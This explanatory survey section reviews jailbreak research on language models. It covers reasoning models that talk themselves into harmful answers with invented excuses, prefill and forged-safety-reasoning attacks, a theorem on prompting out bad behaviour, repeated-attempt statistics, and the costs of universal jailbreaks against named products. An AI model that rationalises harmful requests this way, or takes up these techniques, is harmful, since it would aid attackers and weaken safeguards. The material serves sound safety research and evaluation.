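In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that models can produce such justifications without any adversarial prompt. They studied open-weight models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests before this training and to 60–95% afterwards. In one example, a model was asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. It wrote that this was a problem, then that the user might be a security professional testing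 the shop's defences, and answered. Other models wrote that a question was hypothetical or that answering it could have a benefit.

Yong and Bach did not find any of the typical phrases of self-jailbreaking in the s1.1 models' training data, which consisted of about 1,000 problems in science, mathematics and puzzles. The models could also still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning included a correct statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the requests, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe, but all of these requests were harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

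The researchers computed one direction for compliance and one for perceived harm to see what had changed inside s1.1-7B. At the last token of the prompt, the reasoning model's hidden states already pointed strongly towards compliance, while those of the model it was built from pointed away from it. In one detailed example, sentences in its reasoning that excused the request then lowered perceived harm and further raised compliance. Steering the model towards perceived harm after such a sentence could restore the refusal.

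The first of these results suggests that reasoning is only part of the cause. The model was more inclined to comply before it had written any reasoning, and earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal in models that don't reason. Self-jailbreaking sentences appeared in only 20–60% of the successful cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the model complied without making an excuse. The overall success rates may be somewhat high, because the judge scored harm from 1 to 5 and the success threshold was only 2.

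The excuses a model writes in its reasoning can affect whether it complies. Yong and Bach report that these excuses can jailbreak other models, which had not been through the same training. Most likely, reasoning training made the original models more compliant in general and so more likely to write excuses, which then made a harmful answer even more likely. Forcing the same model to answer without reasoning would show how much the excuses contribute to its compliance.

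### When reasoning strengthens refusal

Yong and Bach reversed the effect by adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of s1.1-7B. The resulting model refused more than 95% of requests on safety benchmarks and kept its ability to reason. Both it and the original model had learned to write long chains of reasoning, so whether reasoning weakens or strengthens refusal seems to depend on whether training has shown the model what to do once it notices that a request is harmful.

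That result applies to plain requests, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes models resistant to jailbreaks. In Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's comparison, training with reasoning did much more to reduce over-refusal than to stop adversarial prompts. A model may reason well about a request it has understood and still accept a false premise in the prompt.

Reasoning seems to offer some protection against prefills. Struppek and colleagues usually placed their prefills at the start of the reasoning. In gpt-oss-120b, these worked on only 25% of requests, because the model typically explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the prefill left the reasoning empty and started the final answer instead, the success rate was at least 99%. The two conditions also differ in where the prefill was placed, but the gap is very large. Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable.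 Its score on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 points with almost every kind of prefill.

DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models behaved differently. After a successful prefill, they often wrote the harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The refusal came just after the tag that ends the reasoning, where a new stage of the output begins. Refusals returned in a similar way when Zhang and colleagues inserted the tags for a new turn. An attacker who can read the reasoning already has the instructions by the time the model refuses, and Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes.

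Two studies of training methods report that reasoning about safety spreads the effects of training over more of the output. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety. On safety prompts, the trained model's predictions differ from the base model's throughout the reasoning and the answer, while on general tasks they hardly differ. This comparison measures how much training changed the model, not whether it became safer, so it can't show by itself that a prefill would fail.

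*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the conversation and state a decision before it answers. The paper compares an aligned and an unaligned model that both use this format, and finds that their differences are spread over the assessment, peak around the decision and then gradually disappear. It argues that this removes the single point of attack at the start of a refusal. However, if the models no longer differ once the decision is written, the protection still depends on who writes the assessment.

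Struppek and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-120b with a prefill that imitated the model's own safety analysis, adapted to each request, and concluded that the request was safe. The success rate rose from 25% to 92.2%, and the answers were longer and more detailed than those the model gave when it skipped its reasoning. Its score on the mathematics problems fell by only 4.8 points. Ye and colleagues studied forged reasoning placed in the user's message instead of the model's answer, where the model likewise relies on an assessment it did not make.

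## What the experiments show about the limits of trained safeguards

Developers have repaired many of the failures that these experiments exposed. For instance, fine-tuning on past-tense examples stopped the past-tense attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning in the user's message. More training might therefore eventually remove jailbreaks. But training may also have limits, because the repairs have often made models refuse more harmless requests or failed to stop attacks with other wordings.

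### A theorem about unwanted behaviour

The best-known argument for a limit comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Roughly, they prove that if a model gives an unwanted behaviour any probability at all, a suitable prompt can make that behaviour likely. They write the probability that the model gives to any text as a mixture of two components:

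P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. A score from −1 to 1 rates how good or bad each sentence is. The theorem makes two assumptions about P₋:

- Its average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
- It stays distinguishable from P₊. On text sampled from P₋, the log of the ratio between the probabilities that P₋ and P₊ give to the next sentence averages more than a fixed positive number β, however long the text becomes.

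Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. At that point the whole model behaves almost as badly as its bad component.

The proof works much like the two-assistant account of many-shot jailbreaking. Each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e^β. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and five sentences are enough to bring out its behavior. Making α a thousand times smaller would require fewer than two more sentences.

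Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some simple defences. With a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, the attacker needs a longer prompt, and the increase is roughly proportional to the system prompt's length. Generating n answers and keeping the best one adds only log(n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. In a conversation, the model's own refusals shift the weight back towards P₊, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

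### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the proof also assumes that the model is a mixture with a persistently bad component that a prompt can bring out. A model that wrote a harmful sentence one time in a thousand, regardless of what came before, would have no such component, so no prompt could make harm more likely. Real chat models do adapt to their context, and many-shot jailbreaking behaves much as the mixture assumption predicts. But developers can try to make the assumption false by training models to recover after a harmful opening, which has partly worked.

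The theorem also limits only the length of the prompt, not the difficulty of finding it. The proof samples the prompt from P₋, and nobody knows how to extract that component from a real model. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the unwanted behaviour, then gave text from the copy to the original chat model. The original took up the behaviour after about three sentences, and its default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Such prompts can therefore be easy to generate for someone with a badly behaved copy of the model. Attackers usually can't make a copy of a closed model, although text from a different model might also work.

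These experiments tested attitudes, such as opposition to immigration, and the theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, whereas a useful answer to a dangerous request has to be long and correct. The theorem also doesn't cover external filters, which can block an answer however likely the model is to write it. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that control a model while it runs.

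### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep nearly the same prompt and simply try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time. If training makes success a thousand times less likely, an attacker who can only repeat the prompt needs about a thousand times as many attempts. In Wolf and colleagues' example, the same reduction in α requires the attacker to add only a sentence or two to the prompt. Making harmful answers rarer therefore helps more against attackers who can only repeat a prompt than against those who can construct a better one.

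The formula applies to a single request, but a benchmark contains many, and some are much harder to get answered than others. The table shows the share of requests with at least one success for two hypothetical models, both with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. Every request has that rate for the first model, while for the second, a tenth of the requests have a rate of 9.1% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%.

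| Attempts per request | Equal difficulty | Mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

When requests vary in difficulty, the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones remain, so progress slows. Applying the formula to the average success rate would therefore greatly overestimate the attacker's success after 100 attempts. A tester who stopped at that point might conclude that the remaining 81% of requests were safe, although most of them would succeed within 1,000 attempts.

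*Escaping Alignment* describes this variation with a model from physics, in which a particle sits in a trap and occasionally gets over the barrier around it. The chance that an attempt produces a harmful answer is

p = e^(−a − h/T)

with a maximum of 1. Here a is a barrier that depends only on the request, h is a barrier that changes whenever the attacker alters the prompt, and T is the sampling temperature. Repeating the same altered prompt means facing the same h again, while a new alteration may bring a lower one. Five numbers describe a language model: the average and spread of a across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that sets the typical size of h, and the correlation between the two.

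The study tested this account on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt. Earlier researchers had fitted power laws to the share of requests that survive repeated attempts. A power law has a constant exponent, but the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after hundreds, as the trap model predicts. When fitted to at most 100 alterations of each prompt, the trap model predicted survival over 10,000 alterations to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. An earlier method that also allowed for varying difficulty was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

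The end of such a curve can also mislead, because once an attacker has succeeded with nearly every request in a benchmark, the curve depends on the single hardest one. Other researchers had reported that attacks become exponentially more effective at this stage, but *Escaping Alignment* attributes the change to the benchmark's limited number of requests.

The absolute success rates are much less reliable than the shape of the curve. In a blind check of answers that the main judge model had flagged as harmful, people judged only 14% to be harmful. With stricter judges, the trap model's predictions were still accurate, but up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer. The strength of the noise also differed between models, so the fitted barriers are a poor way to rank the models by safety.

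Testing can't show whether a request that has never succeeded is impossible or only very difficult. After n independent failures, a success rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at the 95% confidence level. For 10,000 failures, that is 0.03%.

### The cost of breaking a deployed system

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures safety by how much an attacker would have to spend. In July 2026 the researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, tested the flagship models of four companies on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They built attacks by combining 67 known techniques, such as personas, encodings and fixed follow-up messages. One set had 1,000 random combinations, and the other had 500 chosen by an experienced tester. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least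 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's combinations raised the numbers to 385 and 231. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while the estimate for the other two models was more than $14,000.

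The lower figures depend on how the researchers counted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives an average cost of $24 per jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain. This is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so many near-copies of one attack make a model look cheaper to break. A second estimate, which corrects for near-copies and includes the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, is $206 for the same domain.

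The $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 0.3% of such combinations could still work. The researchers are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations, if one exists. The estimate doesn't apply to other search methods, covers only the cost of using the model, and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

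The judge models missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people recognised and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks, so the jailbreak counts are probably too low. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate, but work by Zhu and colleagues suggests that strong models keep most of their ability when jailbroken.

FAR.AI calls the gap between the models fixable because each weakness belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. This is good evidence that the weaker products could be made much safer, but not as good evidence that training could do it. Of the technical report's five recommendations, three add monitors or filters, one is to train models to respect the instruction hierarchy, and one concerns testing.

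A comparison of two Grok versions also suggests a repair limited to biology. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer version was about as vulnerable or more so in the other domains.

### Whether the model or a filter refused

Timm and colleagues also sent each model plain requests, with no jailbreak, and recorded how often the company's API (the interface outside software uses to reach the model) blocked a request before the model generated anything. The table shows their estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, corrected for near-copies, with the share of plain requests blocked in brackets. The shares are averages over two equally large sets of requests.

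| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 (39%) | $307 (1%) | over $14,200 (1%) | over $14,200 (100%) |
| Biological | over $14,200 (82%) | over $14,200 (99%) | over $14,200 (90%) | over $14,200 (100%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 (6%) | $393 (0%) | over $14,200 (11%) | over $14,200 (100%) |
| Explosives | $164 (0%) | $316 (0%) | over $14,200 (8%) | over $14,200 (100%) |
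| Cyber | $206 (0%) | $581 (0%) | over $14,200 (88%) | over $14,200 (100%) |

Biology is the only domain in which random search failed against Grok and Gemini, and the only one in which their APIs blocked most plain requests, so external filters probably explain much of the resistance there. Fable 5's API blocked all 360 plain requests, so the model's zero compliance rate on them gives no evidence about its training.

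Blocking requests before the model answers doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical attack, although its API blocked only 1% of plain chemical requests. Training may explain this resistance, but so may a filter that acts while the model is writing. The researchers also report blocking rates only for plain requests, and a jailbreak can change how often a filter is triggered.

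The failures don't seem to come from an inability to recognise harm in the plain requests. When the researchers asked Grok 4.5 to classify the 144 requests about explosives and cyberattacks, they counted 143 as "harmful", though this figure may be somewhat high because it includes any refusals to classify. Grok was still easy to jailbreak in both domains.

In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, a wider comparison that combines five evaluations, one of which uses common adversarial techniques. The score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out questions on which the right response is a matter of judgement.

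Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. This matters because the index tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup reasonably simulates what an attacker would face, but if a closed model scores higher than an open-weight one, the difference could come from better training, the safety classifiers, or both.

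Even when testers know that a filter blocked a request, they don't learn whether the model would have refused it anyway. To find out, an outside tester would need to run the closed model without its filters, which only the developer can arrange. Anthropic made this comparison using 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and without classifiers, the model's training blocked only about one attack in seven. Anthropic describes the classifiers it launched with Fable 5 as separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses, so that product's safety was not meant to depend on training alone.

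### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues tested only attacks that were fixed in advance. They left out methods that revise an attack in response to the model's answers, because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

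Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attackers had beaten defences that scored well on fixed tests. A fixed test can show that a model is weak, but a good score is much less informative because developers may have trained against the techniques in the test, and an attacker can use others. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they adapted public techniques instead of copying the exact prompts. If an adapted version still works, the patch blocked one wording and left the underlying weakness.

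Amy Chang, who co-wrote the Cisco comparison of single and multi-turn attacks, argues for adaptive testing in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). She says buyers should ask how a model holds up when an attacker adds context, reframes the request or escalates, because real attackers won't stop at the first refusal. Cisco's results showed that the choice of test can also change which product looks safest.

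An adaptive test needs a stated budget. The success rate after a given number of queries, or the expected effort needed for the first success, shows more clearly than "broken" or "not broken" how much protection a safeguard adds.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

A safeguard can be useful even if it is not guaranteed to hold. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team, which had worked with most of the leading developers over two years, found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested. He also says that dedicated engineering had made the attacks much harder to find. This difficulty stops people who lack the skill, money or patience to continue, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the attacker and close the account.

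This argument depends on which other models the attacker can use. Someone refused by Fable 5 can try Grok, so spending more on one product's safeguards protects the public less if an equally capable product is easy to break. FAR.AI makes this point in its launch statement. It applies even more to open-weight models, which attackers can run without filters and jailbreak with a prefill. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also fared worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

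Successful jailbreaks vary in what they provide, from one offensive sentence to reliable, detailed help with a cyberattack. Davies's team concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a harmful project usually needs many answers, all of them accurate. Attack success rates can therefore be misleading, since a model with a low rate may still have a universal jailbreak, and a high rate may come mostly from trivial failures.

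In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, developed with partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the draft includes a scoring model intended to help companies and governments discuss the risk when someone bypasses a model's restrictions. Anthropic also explained how it decides whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block a cybersecurity request. Monitoring suits requests that both defenders and attackers make, because training a model always to refuse them would make it refuse more legitimate requests.

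Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't promise to act. Among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A common severity scale would give companies and outside researchers the same criteria, but a company that rates jailbreaks of its own products has an interest in low scores, so outsiders would need enough access to check the ratings.
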